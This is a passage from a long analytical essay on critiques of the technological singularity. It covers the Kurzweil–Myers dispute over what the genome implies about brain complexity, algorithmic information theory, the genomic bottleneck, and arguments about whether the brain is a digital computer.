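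The economist Robin Hanson, who takes brain emulation seriously, replied that Linden could not get a date from linear progress alone. Linden would also have to say how far neuroscience had come and how fast it was moving. If it had covered 20% of the distance and was gaining 5% per decade, Hanson calculated, the rest would take 160 years. At 20% per decade it would take only 40, which Linden's essay does not rule out. Hanson was willing to defer to Linden on brain science and agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic. He wanted an expert's best estimate because emulation would change society so much that people should prepare for it even if it were a century away.

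Data can also become useful without giving anybody much insight. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, though scientists still lacked a full theory of how proteins fold. Linden's argument is about what people understand, so it does not settle how far a learning program might get with the same data. However, AlphaFold had examples that matched a precise question, and neuroscientists have no comparable collection that pairs the detailed structure of human brains with the thoughts they produce.

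### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson also questioned whether emulation requires understanding the mysteries of consciousness, perception and decision that Linden wrote about. Hanson thought that engineers need only good models of individual cells, which describe how a cell's outgoing signals and internal state depend on the signals it receives. He added in Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality* that people have already built working replacements for organs they only partly understand.

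In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) accepted Linden's claim about linear understanding but denied that it mattered. He argued that people ride bicycles without knowing the physics, and that a copied genetic sequence will work whether or not anybody knows why. He made the same case against Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, writing that brain scanners are improving exponentially and that people need only scan the brain and model it.

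Cannon has a good case about genomes. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a living bacterium with a stripped-down synthetic genome of 473 genes, without knowing what 149 of them did. But a living cell's machinery read that DNA, and a computer has no such machinery. A simulation works only if somebody supplies the rules for how its parts behave, as Allen and Greaves's bird illustrates. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but three decades later nobody could derive the worm's full behaviour from it.

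Cannon expected scanners to capture activity as well as structure, and gave functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as an example. fMRI is a poor example because it tracks changes in blood flow over seconds, in blocks that usually contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a single neuron's signal lasts about a thousandth of a second. Kurzweil told Allen that he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information, and that researchers would need to learn in detail how each type of neuron works. Hanson, Kurzweil and Allen therefore all held that emulation requires knowledge of how the brain's parts behave, but they disagreed about how much more it requires and how soon people will have it.

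Kurzweil relied on nanobots to observe a living brain from within. He expected these tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries by the late 2020s, and gave their width as seven microns, about half that of a typical neuron's cell body. Linden compared the nanobot to a Volkswagen Beetle and the neurons to large SUVs parked half an inch apart in every direction, with vital cables running through the gaps. Those gaps represent about 20 nanometres, so the nanobot is some 300 times too wide to fit through them. It would also need a power source and a way to evade microglia, the brain cells that engulf foreign bodies. Linden considered these problems enormous but not fundamentally unsolvable.

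Cannon answered that nanobots would shrink to nanometres, as transistors had, and pointed to 22-nanometre chips. That name is misleading, because a transistor on such a chip, with its contacts, took up about 90 nanometres, several times the width of the gap. A nanobot also needs sensors, power and a radio. Nobody has yet sent such a device into a human brain.

Allen died in 2018, and his institute now reports that scientists see human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and that it is probably a few decades away, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Kurzweil had expected routine uploading by the late 2030s. The institute's view is close to Allen's and Linden's, since Allen and Greaves also supposed a singularity "might one day occur" and Linden expected scientists to solve the mysteries of the brain eventually.

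### Moving goalposts and borrowed curves

Gerald Loeb, a physician and biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks nobody can date the singularity because science keeps changing the target. *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015) compares AI with space travel. As propeller planes gave way to jets and rockets, writers imagined people colonising the universe. Meanwhile, astronomers found that the Milky Way is one of billions of galaxies, so the known universe grew faster than rockets improved. Similarly, engineers could soon put as many transistors on a chip as a brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that a neuron does vastly more than a transistor.

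Loeb and Linden disagree about progress in their own science. Linden sees it as linear, while Loeb writes of an "exponentially increasing rate of fundamental discoveries" that pushes the goal further away. Both could be right if most discoveries mainly reveal new problems, but their agreement that Kurzweil is wrong counts for less because they disagree about the trend. The astronomical comparison is also flawed, because the distance to the Moon did not change when astronomers discovered other galaxies. Similarly, discoveries about neurons do not make a chip harder to design, even if they may make a brain harder to copy. Loeb himself expected that artificial networks of crude "1950s style neurons" would probably make whole professions obsolete.

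Nordmann objects that proponents borrow a curve from one field and apply it to others. Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to meet it, and cognitive science has no such plan. In his example, brain–machine interfaces let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts predicted that this communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored the intense concentration the method demanded. He argued that scientists would need to know much more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes to overcome that limit.

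In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. Ordinary conversation is about 160 words a minute. The enthusiasts had the date wrong, but Nordmann underestimated how much a program could learn from brain recordings without a theory of thought. The team still needed specialised knowledge of which brain areas control speech and how to implant electrodes there.

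Nordmann also denied that technology as a whole is speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. He was born in 1956 and thought he had seen less progress. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that people might still make an AI that improves itself, even if Nordmann was right.

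Nordmann attributes the idea's popularity to the way experts now work together. An electronics engineer, a physiologist and an economist on the same project have to take one another's statements on trust, so they may be strict about extravagant claims in their own fields and lenient about those in others. Critics have the same problem, because a neuroscientist who judges what AI can achieve also depends on another field.

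In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker describes Kurzweil's plan to recreate his dead father. An AI would combine fifty boxes of letters, bills and other belongings with DNA from the grave and memories that nanobots extract from people who knew him. Kurzweil applies computing ideas to people, calling a person "a mind file". Becker objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, so Kurzweil treats an unsolved problem in neuroscience as a matter of copying data.

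Becker credits Kurzweil with some accurate predictions. In 1990 Kurzweil said that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one defeated the world champion in 1997. In 1999 he said that drones would be common in war by 2009, and they were. But in 2009 he said that by 2024 technology could rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty, and it could not. The specialist critics would expect him to predict machines better than the human body, although three predictions are too few to establish a pattern.

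### Critics who deny that a singularity is possible

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), Braga, who works on social communication, and Logan, a physicist, argue that no computer can ever match human intelligence. "Engineers should not be defining intelligence," they write. They say human intelligence includes qualities that computers cannot have, such as curiosity, imagination, emotion, purpose, values and humour. They also say that a computer has no sense of self, so the information it handles has no meaning for it. Following the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, they describe AI as a "figure" without a "ground", meaning logic without the experience and purposes that surround human thought. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also argue that computers can never match human intelligence, but they reason from the mathematics of complex systems.

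This objection rests on a definition, whereas Linden's rests on a record of how fast a science has advanced. Braga and Logan admit that they chose their list subjectively. They also accept a reviewer's point that a singularity that does not try to duplicate human intelligence is "altogether possible", but they set it aside. Chalmers's argument requires only that kind of singularity, since he defines intelligence by behaviour. Braga and Logan accuse AI specialists of exaggerating their achievements, "as is the case with all specialists". If all specialists exaggerate, neuroscientists may exaggerate how much AI needs their field.

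One of Braga and Logan's replies does not depend on any definition of intelligence. The writer Sam Harris had suggested that a superintelligent machine could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, about a million times as much as a person. They answered that scientific work also requires people to make observations and to design and build the tools they need.

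## The Kurzweil–Myers dispute over the genome and the brain

In August 2010 Kurzweil and the biologist P. Z. Myers argued in public over what the small size of the human genome, a person's complete DNA, implies about the brain. Kurzweil used information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can hold, to argue that the brain's design must be fairly simple. Myers concluded from how embryos grow that Kurzweil did not understand what a genome does.

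### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil presented his calculation at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference. Priya Ganapati's report for *Wired*, *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, gives these steps:

1. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded up to 800 million.
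2. Much of the genome repeats itself. Lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing anything, reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, 25 million bytes is a million lines of code.

Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it.

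Kurzweil had used the argument before, in his 2001 answer to Lanier, which Edge published. He put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, and estimated that a list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would hold a million times as much. He explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves.

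The compression step is weak, because copies of a repeated sequence have mutated separately for millions of years, and programs written specially for human DNA shrink it by only about a fifth. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes is easier to defend as an estimate of how much of the genome matters. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves about 8% of it, or some 60 million bytes. Giving half to the brain is also doubtful. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) points out that an embryo reuses the same proteins in different combinations in different places, so nobody can divide the genome neatly among the organs. But Kurzweil needed neither step to set an upper limit, because even the uncompressed genome, at 750 million bytes, is tiny compared with a list of the brain's connections.

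### The exchange

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers, who taught at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the calculation. He called the premise that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false" and said that it instead contains "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic", which let cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then develops through interactions among a few hundred billion cells, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Myers called the genome the data and the organism's development the program. Anyone starting from DNA would therefore have to simulate all of development.

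Myers used the example of RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids that plays a part in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does only by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others. They found that it activates one group of proteins, inhibits another and helps to control how cells multiply. The 12-byte figure is unfair to Kurzweil, because most of his compression came from repeated DNA and a single gene would shrink much less. At 2 bits a letter, the instructions for RHEB take 138 bytes. Myers's main point doesn't depend on the number, because 138 bytes would not reveal the protein's function either.

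Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would still be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He was right, although AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins by then.

Kurzweil replied that he had spoken of two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA. He used the genome only to set a limit on the brain's complexity, in answer to people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He said researchers would learn the design by studying brains. He also argued, as he later did against Allen, that the brain's structure is repetitive. By his count, the cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains some ten billion copies of a module with four types of neuron.

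Myers still disagreed in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, arguing that if a process starts from a seed of information and later interactions add more, the size of the seed does not limit how complex the result can be. He said nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He accepted that the cortex has a repeating structure, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell there, is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome does not specify the differences. He also complained that Kurzweil had not measured how much neuroscientists knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. AI Impacts later made a similar complaint about Allen and Greaves.

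Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, assessed the dispute in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He sided more with Myers, though he found him too harsh. Novella agreed that some technologies improve exponentially, but thought that understanding the brain gets harder at each step, much as the complexity brake implies. Genome sequencing suited Kurzweil's case because the last tenth was no harder to read than the first. Novella contrasted this with speech recognition, where gains in accuracy had been shrinking. Neural networks greatly improved speech recognition within a few years, which weakened his example.

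Novella's main objection was that no brain exists "prior to its interaction with the environment". The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and language areas need exposure to language. He also did not think that modules simply repeat, since each copy has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and body.

### Testing the limit

Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, makes the disagreement more precise. The algorithmic information in an object, written K, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which contains little information because a one-line program prints it. The digits of pi look random, but a short program produces them too.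 The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself.

A rule in Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) applies directly to Myers's seed. If a computable process f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), give or take a constant. The result can't contain more information than the starting point and the process together. For a brain, the inequality looks roughly like this:

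K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg cell) + K(laws of chemistry) + K(surroundings) + K(chance events) + a constant

Myers was therefore wrong if he meant that interactions among cells add information just because they are numerous and intricate. A billion cells that follow fixed rules add none, just as computing more digits of pi adds almost none. New information has to come from outside the system or from chance. Myers's comparison with Intel works because programmers supplied the games, so it applies to what a person learns but not to the design a person inherits.

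Kurzweil, for his part, counted only the genome. The other terms differ a good deal in how much they might add:

- **The egg cell.** It comes with proteins and chemical marks on its DNA that affect how the embryo reads its genes. Mitchell and Cheney note that the mother's and father's genomes directed the making of these, so much of this information is already in the DNA.
- **The laws of chemistry.** The genome does not have to describe how proteins fold or how membranes stretch, because physics takes care of that. The basic laws are probably short to write down, though very slow to compute with.
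- **The surroundings.** A kitten that spends its first months with one eye closed never sees properly with that eye. But almost any ordinary scene would have been enough, so light can be essential to the design while adding little information to it. Language and memories add far more, and Kurzweil had excluded them.
- **Chance.** Genetically identical animals develop differently even in nearly identical conditions. Every random event that changes a connection can add information, so a complete description of one brain may be vastly longer than a genome.

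Myers could be right about his snowflakes without refuting Kurzweil, because some of the detail in a brain comes from chance. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to divide the shortest description of an object into a structural part and a random part. An engineer who wants a working brain needs only the structural part, since countless versions of the random part would work equally well. But uploading a particular person, which Kurzweil also predicted, requires reproducing the chance details of that person's wiring and everything the person has learned, and the genome does not limit the amount of information in either.

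So Kurzweil's claim holds in the modest sense that the inherited design of a brain needs far less information than a list of its connections. Large AI models show how this can work. A fairly short program uses a great deal of data to produce hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand.

Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code does not hold up. The value of K depends on the programming language, and the constant in the inequality covers the extra code needed to translate from one language to another. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that this makes a single figure for one object "not very meaningful". The genome is in effect written for a living cell. To run it on a computer, programmers would first have to write a model of the cell, and nobody knows how long that program would be. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009)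 argues against counting the cell's machinery, because the same machinery builds organisms of very different complexity from different DNA. That is a good reason to look in the DNA for what distinguishes a human brain from a mouse's, but programmers would still have to model the machinery.

### Short descriptions that are slow or hard to find

Myers's strongest claim, that nobody can work out a brain from the genome without simulating development or studying real brains, also holds up. Biologists have had the short description that Kurzweil measured since they sequenced the human genome, but they still cannot work out a brain from it.

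One reason is running time. The computer scientist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. In *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012), the physicist Peter Grassberger says that life is presumably the prime example of a deep object. He also gives a much simpler example, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Computing N steps takes about N² operations, so ten times as many steps take a hundred times as many operations.

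The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger applies a similar idea to brains in *The Self-Assembling Brain*. At each step of growth, products of some genes change which genes become active next. According to TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he concludes that only running the whole process can produce the result. His argument applies most clearly to attempts to predict a brain from DNA. A researcher who examines a finished brain can skip its development, as Kurzweil proposed to do, but then the genome's small size does not make the task easier.

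Another reason is that a short description, like an encryption key, can be very hard to find. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can calculate K for every object. A limit on the length of the brain's design is therefore very weak evidence of when researchers will discover it, and this was Myers's best reason for objecting to Kurzweil's dates.

### Later research on the genome as a bottleneck

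Several neuroscientists have since used a version of Kurzweil's argument, including Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin in *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016). They estimated that a daily record of every connection in one human brain over a lifetime would fill about 10²² bytes, whereas an embryo builds the whole body from roughly a billion bytes of genetic information. Citing Chaitin, they concluded that the brain is many orders of magnitude less complex than such a record suggests, and that researchers should look for rules of wiring instead of mapping every connection. The comparison exaggerates how redundant the record is, because much of its content would come from experience and chance. But the fact that neuroscientists use the argument shows that it is not just a computer scientist's misunderstanding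 of biology.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, a mismatch that Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory named the "genomic bottleneck". With 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm has so few neurons that its genome could list every connection, but Zador infers in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human genome must hold rules for wiring instead. He also points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of a human's, so genome length is a poor measure of brain complexity.

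Zador's examples of innate behaviour also count against Myers's statement that the genome does not encode the brain's design. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. The mice must inherit something that guides the digging, though the neuroscientist Romain Brette denies that evolution programs brains at all. Mitchell and Cheney reject both "blueprint" and "program" as names for what the mice inherit. They compare the genome to the compressed layer of an AI image generator, which holds no pictures but leads the system to produce new ones of a certain kind.

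*Lost in translation* goes further and concludes from the mismatch that much of the brain's functional architecture must vary from person to person. This does not follow from the numbers alone, because a single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", could wire any number of neurons identically in everyone. Only details that no short rule can generate have to vary, and biologists don't yet know how much of the architecture those details make up.

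In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues from Zador's group tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works without training. They gave each artificial neuron a label of ten binary digits. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of their connection. With 1,973 adjustable numbers, it generated a network with 636,010 that recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own. A random network gets about 10%, and the same network after full training gets 98%. In a video game, the method worked well at about 3,500-fold compression.

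That is good evidence that a small genome can encode a capable network, though 3,500-fold is far less than 600,000-fold, and the model leaves out cells, growth and chance. The researchers also had to find their short description indirectly. For the digits, they trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to it, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

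## The case that the brain is not a digital computer

The genome limits how complicated a brain's inherited design can be, but that limit does not show what kind of machine a brain is. Many critics of the singularity say that the brain is not a digital computer, and few neuroscientists would disagree. But people use that statement to make at least five different arguments. Most describe how brains work, one is about what "computation" means, and only one concludes that no digital machine could do what a brain does.

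### Two meanings of "computer"

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "computer". Most people mean a machine like a laptop, which has a central processor, carries out instructions one after another and keeps its data in a separate memory. Computer scientists usually mean any physical system that could, with enough time and memory, compute every function that a step-by-step procedure can compute. They speak of quantum computers and DNA computers, which work very differently from laptops.

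A brain does not fit the everyday meaning of "digital computer", but it does fit the computer scientists' meaning, because a person with pencil and paper can follow any program by hand. A brain that can follow every program could also do something that no program can reproduce, so the researchers who conclude that the dispute is only about words go too far.

### Architecture

Nearly all computers since the 1940s follow the von Neumann design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from memory and carries out the instructions in order. Von Neumann compared this design with the nervous system in *The Computer and the Brain*, a set of unfinished lectures published in 1958, the year after his death. He began with a similarity. A neuron either fires a pulse or does not, so a pulse can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes his remark that the nervous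 system has a "prima facie digital character".

Von Neumann then argued that the brain's notation is statistical, because neurons often convey information by how frequently they fire. This makes signals more reliable but less precise. If a machine stores 500 as three decimal digits, an error in the first digit can turn it into 900. If a neuron represents 500 by firing 500 times, a lost pulse changes the value by only 0.2%, but the message takes far longer to send. Since small errors build up over a long calculation, von Neumann concluded that the brain must work in fewer successive steps than a computer does. He titled the passage *The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics*.

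The slowness of neurons also suggests that the brain does not work like a laptop. If a neuron needs about five milliseconds for each step, as Kurzweil assumed, a person who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 consecutive steps. No program that does one thing at a time could recognise a face in so few steps, so huge numbers of neurons must be working at once. The brain also has no separate memory. The connections between neurons transform signals as they pass, and changes in those connections store much of what an animal has learned.

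Cobb (2020), a zoologist and historian of science, adds that the brain is an active organ in a body that intervenes in the world, while the comparison with a computer suggests that it passively processes inputs. This is a good criticism of experiments that study sensory neurons without looking at behaviour. It is weaker against the comparison with computers in general, because a robot's computer also acts on the world and responds to the results. Cobb does not want to abandon the comparison yet. He writes in *Why your brain is not a computer* that there is "no agreement" that its limits now outweigh the insight it gives.

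Scientists have a poor record of comparing the brain to machines. Marcus (2015), a cognitive scientist, recalls in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that Descartes likened the brain to a hydraulic pump and Freud to a steam engine, but he defends the comparison to a computer. Unlike pumps, computers can imitate machines built quite differently from themselves. An ordinary processor can imitate a network of 1,000 units that all change at once by working out each unit's new state in turn and then updating them together. It needs at least 1,000 steps where the network needs one, but it can keep up if its steps are fast enough. The brain's architecture may therefore mean that simulating it takes a lot of time or computing power, but it does not make simulation impossible.

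### Continuous signals and noise

A more serious difference is that some of the brain's signals are continuous. Between pulses, the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises and falls smoothly, and a pulse can come at any moment. A digital computer stores each value with a limited number of digits, so it has to round.

In theory, the lost digits could matter. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed in 1995 that a network whose connection strengths had infinitely many exact digits could compute functions that no digital computer can. If brains used such numbers, no digital simulation of them could be complete.

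But noise makes very fine digits useless. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random fluctuations move it by about 1 millivolt. The rest of the cell can then distinguish only about 100 levels, and 7 bits are enough to label them. A program that stores the voltage in 16 bits divides the same range into 65,536 steps of about 0.0015 millivolts, more than 600 times finer than the noise. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that with realistic noise, networks like Siegelmann's can do no more than a digital machine with a fixed number of states.

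A critic could reply that tiny errors grow in a system as sensitive as the brain. If a discrepancy doubled every 10 milliseconds, a rounding error of 0.0015 millivolts would reach 1 millivolt in about a tenth of a second, and the simulation would stop matching the original pulse for pulse. But if a real brain could be started twice from the same state, the two runs would diverge even sooner, because the brain's own noise is already 1 millivolt. A simulation with the right kind of random noise can still behave as the brain might have. This argument assumes that the fluctuations really are noise. If they carried a hidden signal, the simulation would need more digits, though still a limited number unless the signal were infinitely precise.

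The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, writing with Sonya Bahar in 2013, argued that the brain computes in its own way, which is neither digital nor analogue. Neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, unlike the smoothly varying signals of an analogue computer. But the pulses are not digits either, because their rate and timing, which vary by degrees, usually matter more than their place in a string of symbols.

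### What a single neuron does

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of research on dendrites, says that AI systems still rely almost exclusively on such "point neurons". A real pyramidal neuron receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, branches that collect signals and also do some processing of their own.

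One mechanism depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel in the membrane that opens fully only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage nearby is already raised. Several inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore set off a local surge called an NMDA spike, which is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. The branch acts roughly as an AND gate, which responds only when its inputs arrive together.

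In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found dendrites in human brain tissue that respond to either of two inputs but not to both, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR). A single point neuron cannot compute XOR. Suppose it gives its two inputs the weights a and b and fires when the total exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire with no input, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for each input alone, so a and b are both greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs arrive. A network of point neurons needs an extra layer to compute XOR, whereas Gidon's results suggest that a single dendrite can do it.

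Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the difference by training artificial networks to imitate one neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained networks to predict from the same inputs whether the modelled neuron would fire in each millisecond. A network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to match the neuron well. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it did not, this network rated firing as more likely in the first 99.1% of the time.

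When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. For the simplest textbook neuron, a single unit was enough. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers for the full model. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the three worked, reports that simulating one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 point neurons.

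People often quote these figures as if they measured a neuron's complexity, but Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound, because a smaller network that their training had missed might do as well. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, soon found one. Their "ELM neuron" has a set of memory units that fade at different speeds, as quantities such as voltage and calcium do in a cell. A second version also adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch before processing them further. Both matched the same modelled neuron with far fewer adjustable numbers:

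| Network that imitates the neuron | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 |

Most of the 10 million numbers therefore reflected a poor choice of network. The modelled neuron has 1,278 inputs, so the best imitation uses about six numbers per input, where a point neuron would use one. The two still differ substantively, because the imitation also needed around 20 memory units and a point neuron has none. Human neurons may be more complex than the rat neuron in this test. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that a modelled human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's.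 Artificial networks of every depth tested also imitated the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron.

This research shows that a neuron is not equivalent to a transistor or a logic gate, and it raises estimates of how much computing a brain does. But it is a poor basis for claiming that digital machines cannot do what neurons do, because the networks that imitated the neuron ran on digital machines. Beniaguev and colleagues even found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. An important gap in the evidence is that the networks imitated a computer model rather than a living cell, so the results could not capture anything the model left out, such as slow chemical changes or the growth of new connections.

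It may also be possible to make up for simpler neurons by using more of them. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from ELM neurons and found that performance improved both when they added neurons and when they made each neuron more complex. With a fixed total of adjustable numbers, networks did best with neurons of intermediate complexity. When the researchers quadrupled the total on a language task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. This suggests that complex neurons gave brains an evolutionary advantage, and that very simple units may be inefficient for AI. However, the networks were small, and those made of simple units still worked, though less well than others of the same size.

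### Programs, parameters and variables

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the comparison for a different reason. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, he argues that a computer is something a user can program, and that nobody programs a brain. Programming a system means freely changing some part of it to reach a goal. Evolution does not program the brain, because it has no goals and selects among random changes, most of which affect growth generally rather than particular connections. Learning does not program it either, because the rules by which connections change are part of the brain's biology, and a cat cannot use them to program itself to play chess.

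Brette then turns to McCulloch and Pitts's theorem, which made neural networks look like computers. It shows that a network of their simple neurons can carry out any logical function if somebody chooses the right connection strengths. A disorganised pile of transistors could also compute anything if somebody wired it properly, but that does not make the pile a computer. In the model, connection strengths are parameters, which the modeller sets and then holds fixed, and the neurons' activity is a set of variables, which change as the model runs. Brette points out that this distinction is the modeller's choice. In a brain, connection strengths also change as the brain works, so they are variables too, and nobody outside the brain sets them.

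In his earlier blog post, *What is computational neuroscience? (XXXIV) Is the brain a computer (2)*, Brette adds that an algorithm consists of separate steps, like a row of falling dominoes. Physics can describe how a tent sways when somebody pushes it, but that movement has no separate steps. He thinks the brain is more like the tent, because its neurons interact continuously with one another and with the world.

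This is a strong argument against calling the brain a programmed machine, and against some writers' claim that evolution wrote its software. One reply is that people are programmable in a limited sense, since a person can learn a new procedure from written instructions and carry it out. Brette could answer that the person must first understand the instructions and agree to follow them, which a computer need not do. The split between parameters and variables is also less clear in AI than he suggests. During training, a fixed rule changes a network's connection strengths after each batch of examples, so at that stage they are also variables.

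Whether a system is programmable has little to do with whether a computer can reproduce its behaviour. The chip in a cheap pocket calculator has fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, yet any laptop can imitate it. Weather is not programmable and has no separate steps, but forecasters simulate it by calculating its changes over short intervals. A program can also simulate a system whose connections change, by updating the connections as it runs. In the blog post, Brette separates what a device does from how it does it. A heated box of gas, for example, "computes" pressure from temperature without following any algorithm, and a computer can get the same answer by multiplying. He adds that a brain is more than a function from stimulus to response, because its response also depends on its current state and it is active even without a stimulus. A simulation can allow for both by keeping a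 record of the state, as a weather model does.

### Computation and the observer

John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that computation is not a physical property. A stone has mass whether or not anybody is looking, but it represents a number only if somebody treats it that way. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, explain Searle's idea with a dollar bill, which would still be paper but no longer money if there were no people to observe it. Searle thought that under a loose enough interpretation even the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules was bound to match the program. We would then learn nothing about the brain by calling it a computer.

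An electronic gate illustrates his point, because its physical properties don't determine which function it computes. Suppose its output voltage is high when both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same gate computes OR, since its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

The gate in this example produces the same voltages under either description, and any machine that contains it works the same way. Searle could match the wall's molecules to a program only after the fact. If he had pressed a different key, the wall would not have changed the way a word processor must. Chalmers and others therefore hold that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right steps with different inputs. Very few objects meet this condition for any given program.

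In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, the neuroscientist Michael Halassa offers a biological reply. He accepts that the brain is nothing like a laptop, but argues that it computes in the broad sense. A mathematical description is not enough to show this, he argues, because mathematics describes pendulums too. The brain's signals must also represent something that matters to the animal, and the rest of the brain must use them for what they represent.

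His main example is a circuit that helps a fly to navigate. A fly in a crosswind may point one way and drift another, so it has to combine the direction of its body with its movement relative to its body to get its direction of travel through the world. The circuit represents a direction as a wave of activity across a row of neurons. The position of the peak gives the angle, and the height of the wave gives the strength. This format makes it easy to add directions, because the sum of two waves of the same length is another wave, and its peak lies exactly where the sum of the two arrows would point. For example, an arrow 3 units long pointing north and one 4 units long pointing east add up to an arrow 5 units long that points about 53 degrees east of north. The corresponding waves give the same answer:

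3 cos x + 4 sin x = 5 cos(x − 53°)

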